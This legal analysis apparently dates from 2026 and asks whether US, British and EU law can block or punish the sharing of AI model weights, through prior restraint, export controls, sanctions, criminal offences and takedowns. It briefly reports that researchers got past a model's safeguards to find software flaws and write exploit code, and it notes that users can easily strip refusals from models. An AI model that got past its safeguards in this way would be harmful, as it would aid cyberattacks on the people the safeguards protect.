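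Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would make it very hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case about the risk. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

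Some of what critics dislike about this draft would help it in court, because it makes the government sue and prove its case, as *Freedman* requires. But the draft goes further than the Constitution demands. *Freedman* doesn't stop Congress from telling judges to weigh the danger of a release, and in the TikTok case the Supreme Court deferred to officials' predictions. Congress could correct the imbalance that Calvin identified without making the law more vulnerable. A judge's involvement would not by itself make an order constitutional, since a judge also issued the order against the *New York Times*.

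| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Does it cover open-weight release? | Does it reach individuals and re-distributors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by refusing approval | Apparently, since developers need approval for any release of an advanced model | Hashim and colleagues mention no duties for them |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | Apparently, since testing comes before any outside deployment | Hashim and colleagues describe duties for AI companies only |
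| FRONTIER Act | A court in the June draft; the revised bill gives the government power to block | Yes, expressly in the July text | Only those who trained a very large model |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Hashim mentions no exception for it | Its blocking orders are aimed at developers |

These proposals mainly regulate whoever first publishes a model. If a large model leaked and other people began sharing it, the July text of FRONTIER would require the developer to report the theft, but it would give prosecutors no basis for a case against the people sharing it.

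### One statute in three versions

Suppose Congress wants to keep models off the internet if they can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. It sets up an official test with 20 simulated power stations, and a model counts as dangerous if it gets into at least ten. A start-up in Ohio has trained a model and wants to publish the weights. Congress could write the law in three ways:

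- **Open-ended licence.** The start-up needs the Commerce Department's approval. The department can refuse whenever it thinks a release would be bad for national security. It has no deadline, and no court can review its decision.
- **Licence with safeguards.** The department has 30 days to run the test. If the model gets into fewer than ten stations, or the department misses its deadline, the start-up may publish. Otherwise the department has to sue and prove the result, and a judge must rule within another 30 days.
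- **Criminal ban.** Nobody needs permission, but it is a crime for anyone to publish the weights of a model knowing that it got into ten or more stations.

A court would probably strike down the open-ended licence before considering how dangerous the model is. The licence has the same faults as the old encryption rules, and it would fail even under the more relaxed approach of the Chicago parks case, because "bad for national security" gives officials almost no standard to apply. An official could refuse a licence because the start-up's founder had criticised the President, and nobody could prove it. Delay also does harm, because models age so quickly that a six-month wait for a decision could make the release worthless.

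In the other two versions, the outcome depends on what a machine did in a test, regardless of what the start-up believes or wants to say, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Protecting the power supply is clearly an important interest. The threshold exempts harmless models, and the start-up can still publish papers about its model, including its training method. If the test instead measured how well the model explains virus-growing to a beginner, the government should prepare for the stricter approach of *Humanitarian Law Project*.

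The licence with safeguards meets all of *Freedman*'s procedural requirements, and the start-up waits at most 60 days for a first ruling. Maryland's censors could ban a film that a court found obscene, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. The file is protected, so the judge would still have to decide whether the government may keep it from the public at all. A judge who used Stewart's standard might say that success against 12 simulated power stations doesn't prove immediate damage to any real one. A judge who saw the licence as a neutral safety rule would probably find that evidence sufficient. For a model that attacks computers by itself, a judge seems slightly more likely to treat the licence as a safety rule.

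The criminal ban looks safest because it isn't a prior restraint, and Justice White's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case supports the idea that the government may sometimes punish what it cannot stop beforehand. The ban's main weakness is its breadth, because it would also cover a researcher who sends the weights to three colleagues. Congress could exempt transfers to people who keep the file secure. The exemption should depend on how recipients secure the file, because exempting only universities would raise the problem in *Sorrell*, where the law favoured some speakers over others.

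Now suppose someone steals the weights, and within a week 40 websites are offering them. A student in Ohio then uploads the file to another site. The two licences bind the developer, so they no longer matter much. The student has broken only the criminal ban, and argues that punishing one more upload would not protect any power stations.

The argument would probably fail. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about noise in Central Park, the Supreme Court held that judges should assess a content-neutral rule by its relation to the overall problem, not by how much it achieves in an individual case. The trial judge in *Corley* reasoned similarly about people who posted the DVD program. An order requiring the student to take the file down would be harder to justify, because its only purpose is to keep that copy from the public. Such an order achieves little once others have published,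 as the end of the *Progressive* case shows.

The student's position would get stronger over time. If foreign developers openly published models that could get into 18 of the 20 stations, a ban on a model that could get into ten would be difficult to defend even as a general rule. Congress could address this by requiring the department to review the threshold every year. It probably shouldn't allow a release just because one comparable model is already public, since each dangerous release would then make the next one legal. The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind.

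The government could also defend the ban more easily against a well-known hub than against the student. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A site with millions of visitors is an obvious chokepoint. Enforcing the ban against the student would bring little benefit. If the upload was a compressed version under a new name, prosecutors would also have to show that this version still gets into ten stations.

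## Do export controls and sanctions reach weights that anyone can download?

The bills before Congress would create new powers over AI models, but the government could also try to use powers it already has. Export controls restrict what Americans send to foreigners, while sanctions and technology rules restrict what Americans buy or accept from them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control to force two of Anthropic's closed models offline worldwide, but the export rules have a large exception for anything already published.

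### How the export rules apply to a file

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything in the United States and American items abroad, but most of these items can be exported without a licence. For example, the regulations cover a box of pencils in Ohio, but anyone may post it to France. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code.

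Exports include electronic transfers, so emailing a file to someone in Berlin is an export to Germany. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. This is called a deemed export, and the rules treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Texas may therefore need the same licence to show a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague as to send it to India. Lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, and the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code.

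The regulations have an exception for published material. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting a document in an open library or posting a file on a public website is enough. Commerce still regulates some published encryption software, as well as files that are ready to load into a machine that will make a gun.

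### One upload and two downloads

Suppose a US citizen in Ohio trains a model and posts the weights on a public hub, under a licence that lets anyone copy and share them. An engineer in Berlin and an Indian student in Chicago both download the file. If the file were private, either download could be an export, the first because it sends the file to Germany and the second because it gives the file to a foreign person on American soil. But the weights count as published because they are on a public site and anyone may share them, so the export regulations don't apply. The developer needs no export licence and doesn't have to find out who is downloading.

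The answer changes if the programmer shares the weights privately.

| What the programmer does | How the export rules apply |
|---|---|
| Posts the weights on a public hub | They don't, because the weights are published |
| Emails unpublished weights to the engineer in Berlin | An export to Germany, which needs a licence if the item, the recipient or the use calls for one |
| Gives unpublished weights to the Indian student in Chicago | A deemed export to India if weights count as technology, with the same conditions for a licence |
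| Gives unpublished weights to a US citizen in Chicago | Not an export |
| Emails a private derivative of Kimi K3 to Berlin | Probably an export to Germany, because the derivative isn't published even though K3 is |

The programmer has more freedom to give the file to the whole world than to one German because the exclusion protects public knowledge. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, traces the exclusion to the First Amendment's concern for free access to information.

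It is not always clear whether the exclusion applies. A licence that forbade people to pass the file on would probably keep the weights from counting as published, but a requirement to credit the developer probably wouldn't. It is harder to say whether weights count as published if the hub makes people apply for access before they can download.

An official might also argue that uploading the weights was itself an unlicensed export because they were still private at that moment. This argument seems weak, since section 734.7 lists posting on the internet as a way to publish. Leaks are a harder case because the section doesn't specify who has to make the file public. Someone sharing stolen weights could claim that the thief had published them, and a prosecutor would reply that the owner had never lifted its restrictions.

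### The control on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would need a licence to send anyone abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the rule excluded open-weight models. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion said that no publicly known model exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold at the time.

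The rule also covered large closed models that developers abroad trained in data centres full of controlled chips. The weights, including fine-tuned or compressed versions, were subject to American export rules wherever they went next. Publishing a model exempted it from the control, so a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Paris but not to post them online for anyone to download.

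In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* contrasts this hands-off approach with what the administration did a year later. The government stopped enforcing the rule, but the provision on foreign-made weights was still in BIS's published regulations in April 2026. A later administration could presumably start enforcing that provision faster than it could write a new one.

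### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either.

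The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Anthropic explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which such a letter could hardly reach.

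BIS calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter. It lets the bureau tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that a particular transaction needs a licence. BIS had often used such letters to block sales of chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018**, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
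- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations**, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision was a strange basis for an order that covered every foreigner. People with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a nurse in Norway, lost access on the theory that a Russian spy might use the model. The Harvard Law Review essay also points out that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. Mayer Brown considered the worldwide requirement unprecedented, although it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

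On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Anthropic had first made security commitments, promising to give government testers earlier access to important new models and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. It had also trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

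Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, which its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed at the end of July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government could try the same legal theory again.

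The letter cut off access to two models for hundreds of millions of people within hours. This worked because one American company controlled the servers, and no company has comparable control over published weights.

### Using a model or receiving its weights

The main legal objection to the June order is that using a hosted model isn't an export. A user in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on a server in the United States. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the agency's export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to some remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't go that far. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that the rules were meant for separate transfers of an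 identifiable item from one party to another, so they are an awkward fit for a service that anyone can use at any time.

The government could respond that access lets a rival copy the model's abilities by distillation, so providing enough answers amounts to handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay gives a reason to doubt that this argument would work. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

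Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. That could justify controls on some answers, but it would be a much weaker reason to block a Canadian lawyer from summarising contracts, unless the safeguards were too poor to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves and didn't mention particular outputs.

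These objections mostly don't apply when someone transfers the weights themselves. The transfer has a sender, a recipient and an identifiable time when the file left the country. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. If Commerce treats weights as technology, though, it should be able to identify a controlled item that they help people develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter didn't identify one. If Commerce treated weights as object code instead, the Ohio programmer would still need to worry about export controls when sharing them with the engineer in Berlin, but not with the student in Chicago.

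### Why publication may still escape

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the published exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible way out of export controls. The exclusion seems a poor fit for Fable, which the public could use but not copy, and it fits open weights much better.

Suppose Lutnick had sent Amazon a similar letter the day before it published the weights of Ergo. Amazon would clearly have needed a licence to send the file privately to a customer in Germany. It could have argued that it didn't need one to post the file publicly, because posting would take the weights outside the regulations. Commerce would have replied that the licence requirement came first, and that Amazon could not escape it by releasing the file to everyone without a licence. No court appears to have decided this question for model weights. A company with government contracts would almost certainly obey the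 letter and dispute it afterwards.

Commerce could avoid the argument by changing section 734.7. The regulations state that they don't define the limits of BIS's legal powers, so BIS could add weights above some danger threshold to the section's existing exceptions for encryption and gun files. The gun paragraph would make a good template because it covers only files that are ready for a machine to use. A licence requirement for posting weights would then face the same free-speech objections as the encryption rules of the 1990s.

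It would also be hard to carry out. The encryption rules still require precautions against foreign downloads of controlled software. For some products, these include checking the internet address of every system abroad that requests the file. An address may show roughly where a visitor is, but not that a visitor in Chicago is an Indian citizen. Anthropic had accounts for its users and still couldn't sort them by nationality. A hub that lets people download without an account has even less information about them. An article in Just Security on software exports argues that developers would have to verify their users' identities, which would destroy the main benefit of an open model.

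The government could leave out the deemed-export part. A former official told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally done this for emerging technologies because it worried about the effect on American business. A hub would then only have to block visitors from abroad, though they could get past the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

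Even a perfect export control would do little to prevent misuse at home. An American who gives weights to another American in the United States hasn't exported anything, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. If controls work only at chokepoints, as Khawam argues, the obvious chokepoint before publication is the developer. After publication, it is more likely to be computing power, at least for a model as large as K3, but a small model that runs on a laptop has no such chokepoint.

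### Sanctions and the exemption for information

Export controls are the wrong tool for stopping an American from downloading K3 from a foreign server, because the download brings a file into the country. Tech Policy Press reported that in the summer of 2026 some officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The Treasury Secretary's threat of sanctions was better suited, because sanctions can also cover imports.

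Sanctions usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury used against Tornado Cash. Under the Act, the President must first declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list, an American company could no longer sign a contract with Moonshot or pay for its online service. It is much less clear whether the company could still download Moonshot's K3 weights for free.

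The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and strengthened in 1994, bars the President from using the Act to restrict the import or export of information or informational materials, directly or indirectly. It covers commercial and free material in any format, and lists books, films, photographs and CD-ROMs as examples. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use the Act to remove TikTok from American app stores. Two federal judges blocked the attempt, partly because banning the app would indirectly stop people from sharing videos, which are informational materials. Congress later passed its own TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. Such a law doesn't depend on the President's emergency powers.

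Nobody knows whether model weights are informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay says that Fable and its outputs arguably are, and Legion made this argument in its complaint. Someone who downloads K3 would have a somewhat better case than Legion, because the Treasury's sanctions rules generally apply the exemption only to material that already exists, and a published weights file is complete before anyone downloads it. A custom model that an American bank ordered from Moonshot would not qualify. The government would answer, much as it would in a free-speech case, that weights are a working tool. But the Berman Amendment is very broad, and an American who only downloaded a file would have a fair chance of winning.

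The government would also have to show that the downloader had dealt in Moonshot's property, the point on which the Treasury lost *Van Loon*. A company that publishes weights under a licence has a stronger ownership claim than anyone had over the Tornado Cash contracts, but it can't stop people from using copies they already have.

### Rules on foreign technology

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019, also lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from buying or using information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The department's rules name China as a foreign adversary. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the order is unsuitable for the Fable dispute because its purpose is to keep foreign technology out. That purpose makes it better suited to restricting Chinese weights.

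In June 2024 Commerce used these rules to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky also had to stop updating its existing customers' software that September. The department said that people who kept using the software would not face penalties. It didn't need to punish them, because antivirus software becomes much less useful without updates.

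A similar order against K3 could stop American cloud companies from offering the model. It would have less effect on someone with a private copy, since a weights file works just as well without its developer's involvement. The order also relies on the emergency-powers Act, so a challenger could raise the exemption for informational materials again.

### Senator Hawley's bill and the sanctions proposals

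Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a much broader ban in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, as well as exporting American AI technology to China. Violating the import ban would have carried the same criminal penalties as violating the export rules.

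Congress did not pass the bill. The Berman Amendment would not have blocked it, because the amendment limits the President, not Congress. The bill was broad enough to cover a student who downloaded a Chinese model to do homework, unlike the 2026 bills on frontier AI. The student could have cited *Lamont*, in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. In practice, violations would also have been hard to detect, because import bans normally rely on customs officers, who do not inspect downloads.

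The 2026 sanctions proposals mainly targeted the Chinese labs and American companies that dealt with them. Such sanctions would have been easier to enforce, but it was unclear whether they would have banned the weights. Zhipu's weights had stayed online after the company was put on a trade blacklist. Treasury sanctions would cut off payments to the labs, but a cloud company that runs its own copy of Moonshot's K3 may pay Moonshot nothing.

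Sanctions could still lead large platforms to remove K3, as GitHub briefly removed Tornado Cash's code. The platforms' lawyers would probably be just as cautious about a sanctioned lab's weights, especially while the meaning of "informational materials" was in doubt, but people sharing K3 by torrent have no legal department to advise them against it.

### Criminal penalties for individuals

Under the Export Control Reform Act, companies and individuals can be fined up to $1 million for a wilful violation, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The emergency-powers Act sets the same maximums. According to a Justice Department forfeiture complaint, the export offence also covers attempts, conspiracies and causing someone else to commit a violation. The government can impose civil fines without proving that a violation was wilful.

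A person generally acts wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which regulation it breaks. Someone who posted weights on a public hub could argue that they honestly believed section 734.7 allowed it. Prosecutors would have a much better case against an employee who secretly sent a closed model's weights to a Chinese military laboratory, because the weights were never public and the secrecy would suggest that the employee knew it was illegal.

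## Which laws already punish people for sharing certain models?

Under American export law, individuals can be imprisoned for sharing weights only in unusual cases, such as a theft from a closed lab. Britain has come closer to banning ordinary people from sharing weights. In April 2026 it enacted two offences covering AI models for making child abuse images or fake nudes, and people who supply such models can be imprisoned. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but it hardly affects people who only pass the file on.

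### Child abuse image generators in Britain

British law already banned AI-generated child abuse images, but not the models tuned to produce them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks such images, found an anonymous webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

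Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child abuse images. It also criminalises possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which plainly covers a file of weights. It probably also covers the small add-on files that hobbyists combine with a general image model to change the images it produces.

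The offence depends on what someone made the model for, not on everything it can do. The factsheet says it "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. The statute has no separate exemption for developers, but the words "made or adapted for use" should protect those who make general image models. A model tuned for adult pornography is a harder case, since it may easily produce abuse images even if nobody designed it to. A prosecutor would need evidence of its purpose, perhaps from the training images, the file's name or the sample pictures posted with it.

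Someone charged with possessing or supplying the file must prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect, so prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge. Suppose a student in Leeds shares a folder of 200 image models by torrent, and one of them is an abuse model under a new name. The prosecutor has to show that the student supplied the file and that someone had made it for creating abuse images. The defence should succeed if the student got the file from an ordinary art site with an innocent description, but would probably fail if it came from a forum where people trade abuse images. An American prosecutor would probably have to prove the student's knowledge because of the Supreme Court's ruling on the Los Angeles bookseller.

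The intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people investigating crime also have defences. Someone who received a model without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A separate part of the Act lets a minister permit approved organisations to possess such models for testing.

An internet service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was at the time and promptly removes it on finding out. Section 72 doesn't require the service to search for such files. It became law without an amendment that Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. The amendment would have made online services, including chatbots, assess how likely people were to use them to create abuse images. Services supervised by Ofcom would have had two working days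 to report any risk they found.

The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, so the student couldn't avoid it by uploading the folder from Spain. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and in England and Wales anyone sentenced to at least a year goes on the sex offenders register.

The offence was apparently still not in force in early December 2026. On 25 August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it and the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland as "prospective". DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's note for police forces, says that only certain provisions started on 29 June. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* reported that several other offences in the Act had taken effect, but not this one. Until it starts, prosecutors can charge people over the images but not over the model.

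### Tools for making fake nudes

Britain's other new offence, on nudification tools, took effect in England and Wales on 29 June 2026, under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The table compares the two offences.

| | Child abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | The same, except possessing |
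| Which models are covered | Those that someone made or adapted for creating abuse images | Those that a reasonable person would consider the accused made or supplied for creating fake intimate images |
| Main defence, which the accused must prove | No knowledge and no cause to suspect (for possession and supply) | All reasonable steps to prevent use without the pictured person's consent |
| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Three years |
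| In force in early December 2026 | Apparently not | Yes |

The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), describes the nudification offence as one of strict liability. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the accused intended, only what they did and how a reasonable person would see it. The departments argue that it is fair to make the accused prove that they took "reasonable steps", because they know what precautions they took.

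That defence suits a company that offers its model through a website better than someone who publishes weights, because the company can block requests and ban customers. The publisher can do neither after the download, and users can easily remove trained refusals. A court might therefore expect the publisher to have made the model bad at drawing nudes before release, for example by keeping such pictures out of its training data. Developers of general image models should rarely need the defence, because the prosecutor must first show that a reasonable person would think they supplied the model for this use.

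The police had little time to use the offence in 2026. The Home Office published its guidance on how to apply it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, and no conviction appears to have been reported by early December.

### Elsewhere in Europe

Germany has had a similar offence for hacking software since 2007. Section 202c of its criminal code sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for preparing certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Security professionals worried that it would cover the tools they use to test their own networks. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that it covers only programs that someone developed or altered with the aim of committing such crimes, not every program suitable for them. That aim must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design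 or in how the seller advertises it. The section could presumably apply to a language model that someone had trained to hack banks and then advertised to thieves, but it would not apply to a general coding model that was also good at hacking them.

In June 2025 the European Parliament backed new criminal rules on AI systems designed mainly for child sexual abuse. In 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation was urging the EU to act, after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of that year than in all of 2025.

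### What the AI Act can order

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. A provider is any individual or organization that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Providers outside the EU have the same duties, so the Act can apply to Moonshot if it offers K3 in the EU.

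The Act exempts developers of open models from preparing the usual technical documents for regulators and business customers. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

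The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't provide for prison, and it requires fines to be proportionate, so an individual would be unlikely to face anything near the maximum.

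A recall is hard to apply to a file that people have already downloaded. The Act defines a recall for AI systems, not for models by themselves, as a measure that aims to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the Commission recalled a model whose weights were on a hub, in a Munich company's product and on a student's laptop in Lyon, the developer could delete the hub page and write to the company if it knew the company was using the model. It probably wouldn't know about the student, and many open licences would give it no clear right to tell either of them to stop. Since the definition covers measures that "aim" at a result, the developer might comply by making a serious attempt, even if most copies survived.

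For open weights, a recall order would mostly amount to a withdrawal. It could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but Article 93 doesn't let the Commission send the order to everyone who has a copy.

### Does a hobbyist become a provider?

A hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's model normally does not become its provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, which would cost millions of dollars. Even then, the hobbyist's duties would cover only the modification.

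People with no business may have another defense, because the Act counts a model as being on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can be commercial, for instance if it advertises a paid service, but a student who posts a model for fun has a good argument that theirs isn't. Someone who only re-uploads another developer's weights isn't a provider, because they haven't developed a model.

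The AI Act's duties on model providers would therefore not apply to someone who removes a model's refusals, which is the most dangerous kind of low-compute modification. Removing them takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, well below the Commission's threshold. The person might still be committing a crime under national law if they did it for a criminal purpose.

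### Freedom of expression under Article 10

Britain and all the EU countries belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether a country has violated it. The court asks four things about a restriction:

- **Legality.** Is the rule clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids?
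- **Legitimate aim.** Does it pursue an aim that Article 10 lists, such as national security, preventing crime or protecting other people's rights?
- **Necessity.** Is there a "pressing social need" for it?
- **Proportionality.** Does it restrict expression, or punish people, more than that need justifies?

Whether weights are speech matters much less here than in the United States. In 2013 the Strasbourg court considered the convictions of two founders of The Pirate Bay, a BitTorrent file-sharing site. It accepted that Article 10 covered what they did, even though most of the material infringed copyright, but rejected their complaint as clearly unfounded because Sweden had good reasons to protect copyright and the expression wasn't political. A court could treat someone who shares an abuse model the same way, without long litigation over whether weights are expression.

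European governments also get more leeway. The Strasbourg court allows them a "margin of appreciation", which is wide on moral questions and commercial expression and narrow on political debate. It weighs the harm against the restriction case by case, rather than choosing between strict and intermediate scrutiny as American courts do. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, only declare that it conflicts with the Convention. The law then stays in force until Parliament changes it.

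The British offence on abuse models should fairly easily survive a challenge under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. It protects children, the models have almost no lawful use, and the government can permit testing. Its weakest point is probably the burden of proof it places on someone who shared a file innocently, but that concerns the right to a fair trial more than freedom of expression. For the nudification offence, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice examined fair trial and property rights but did not discuss Article 10.

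A ban on general models would be harder to justify, particularly after publication. In the 1980s, British courts stopped newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the orders were justified at first but violated Article 10 once the book was on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. Someone who re-uploads K3 would cite this ruling. The government could answer that it aims to limit who can use the model, not to keep it secret, but it would need evidence that removing further copies still limited use.

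### Illegal purpose or dangerous capability

The British and German offences all depend on a model's criminal purpose, so a ban based on a model's ability to break into power stations would work quite differently.

A prosecutor can prove purpose with ordinary evidence, such as a folder of training images, an advertisement or messages to buyers. Proving capability requires testing the model, and the result can depend on how hard the testers try. Purpose can be hard to prove too, because a careful offender could give the model a neutral name, delete the training data and describe the model as an art project.

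The two definitions also affect different people. A purpose-based ban mostly affects people who make or trade criminal tools, many of them individuals, while a capability-based ban mainly affects the firms that can afford to train powerful models, and then anyone who passes those models on, even without bad intentions.

A ban based on a model's capabilities would prevent far more lawful use than a ban on models tuned to produce child abuse images. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to run one of those models, and the law can make exceptions for those who do. But a model that can attack a power station may also be the best one available for finding the security flaws that attackers exploit, or for writing a shop's accounting software. Banning its weights would take these uses away from people who can't use the model through a company's servers.

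A purpose-based ban does little about a dangerous general model. Nobody at Moonshot built K3 to help criminals, so a law like section 72 would not cover it, however capable it was. The offence also leaves ordinary image models legal, so if the police seize an abuse model, another offender can download the same ordinary model and tune it again. For abuse images this may be acceptable, because the law can still punish each person who makes or shares the tuned version. It is much less acceptable where one successful misuse could kill thousands of people. In that case a legislature would have better reason to restrict the general model before its first publication, even though some lawful use would be lost.

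## Can model hubs find and remove a banned model?

A model hub such as Hugging Face can delete a file within minutes of deciding to. A ban on hosting therefore depends on whether the law can make hubs act and whether they can recognise a banned model when someone uploads it again. In early December 2026, American law gave hubs only weak reasons to remove weights. Hubs can easily recognise exact copies of a file but have much more trouble recognising models derived from it.

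### Copyright takedown notices

The usual way to get a file off an American website is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the film studios used against Corley. A different part of the Act sets out the procedure:

1. The copyright owner writes to the host, identifies the work and the address of the copy, and states in good faith that the copy is unauthorised.
2. The host promptly removes the file and tells the uploader.
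3. The uploader can send a counter-notice, which must give a name and address, state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept that a US federal court can hear the case.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner.
5. If the owner doesn't sue within 10 to 14 business days, the host puts the file back.

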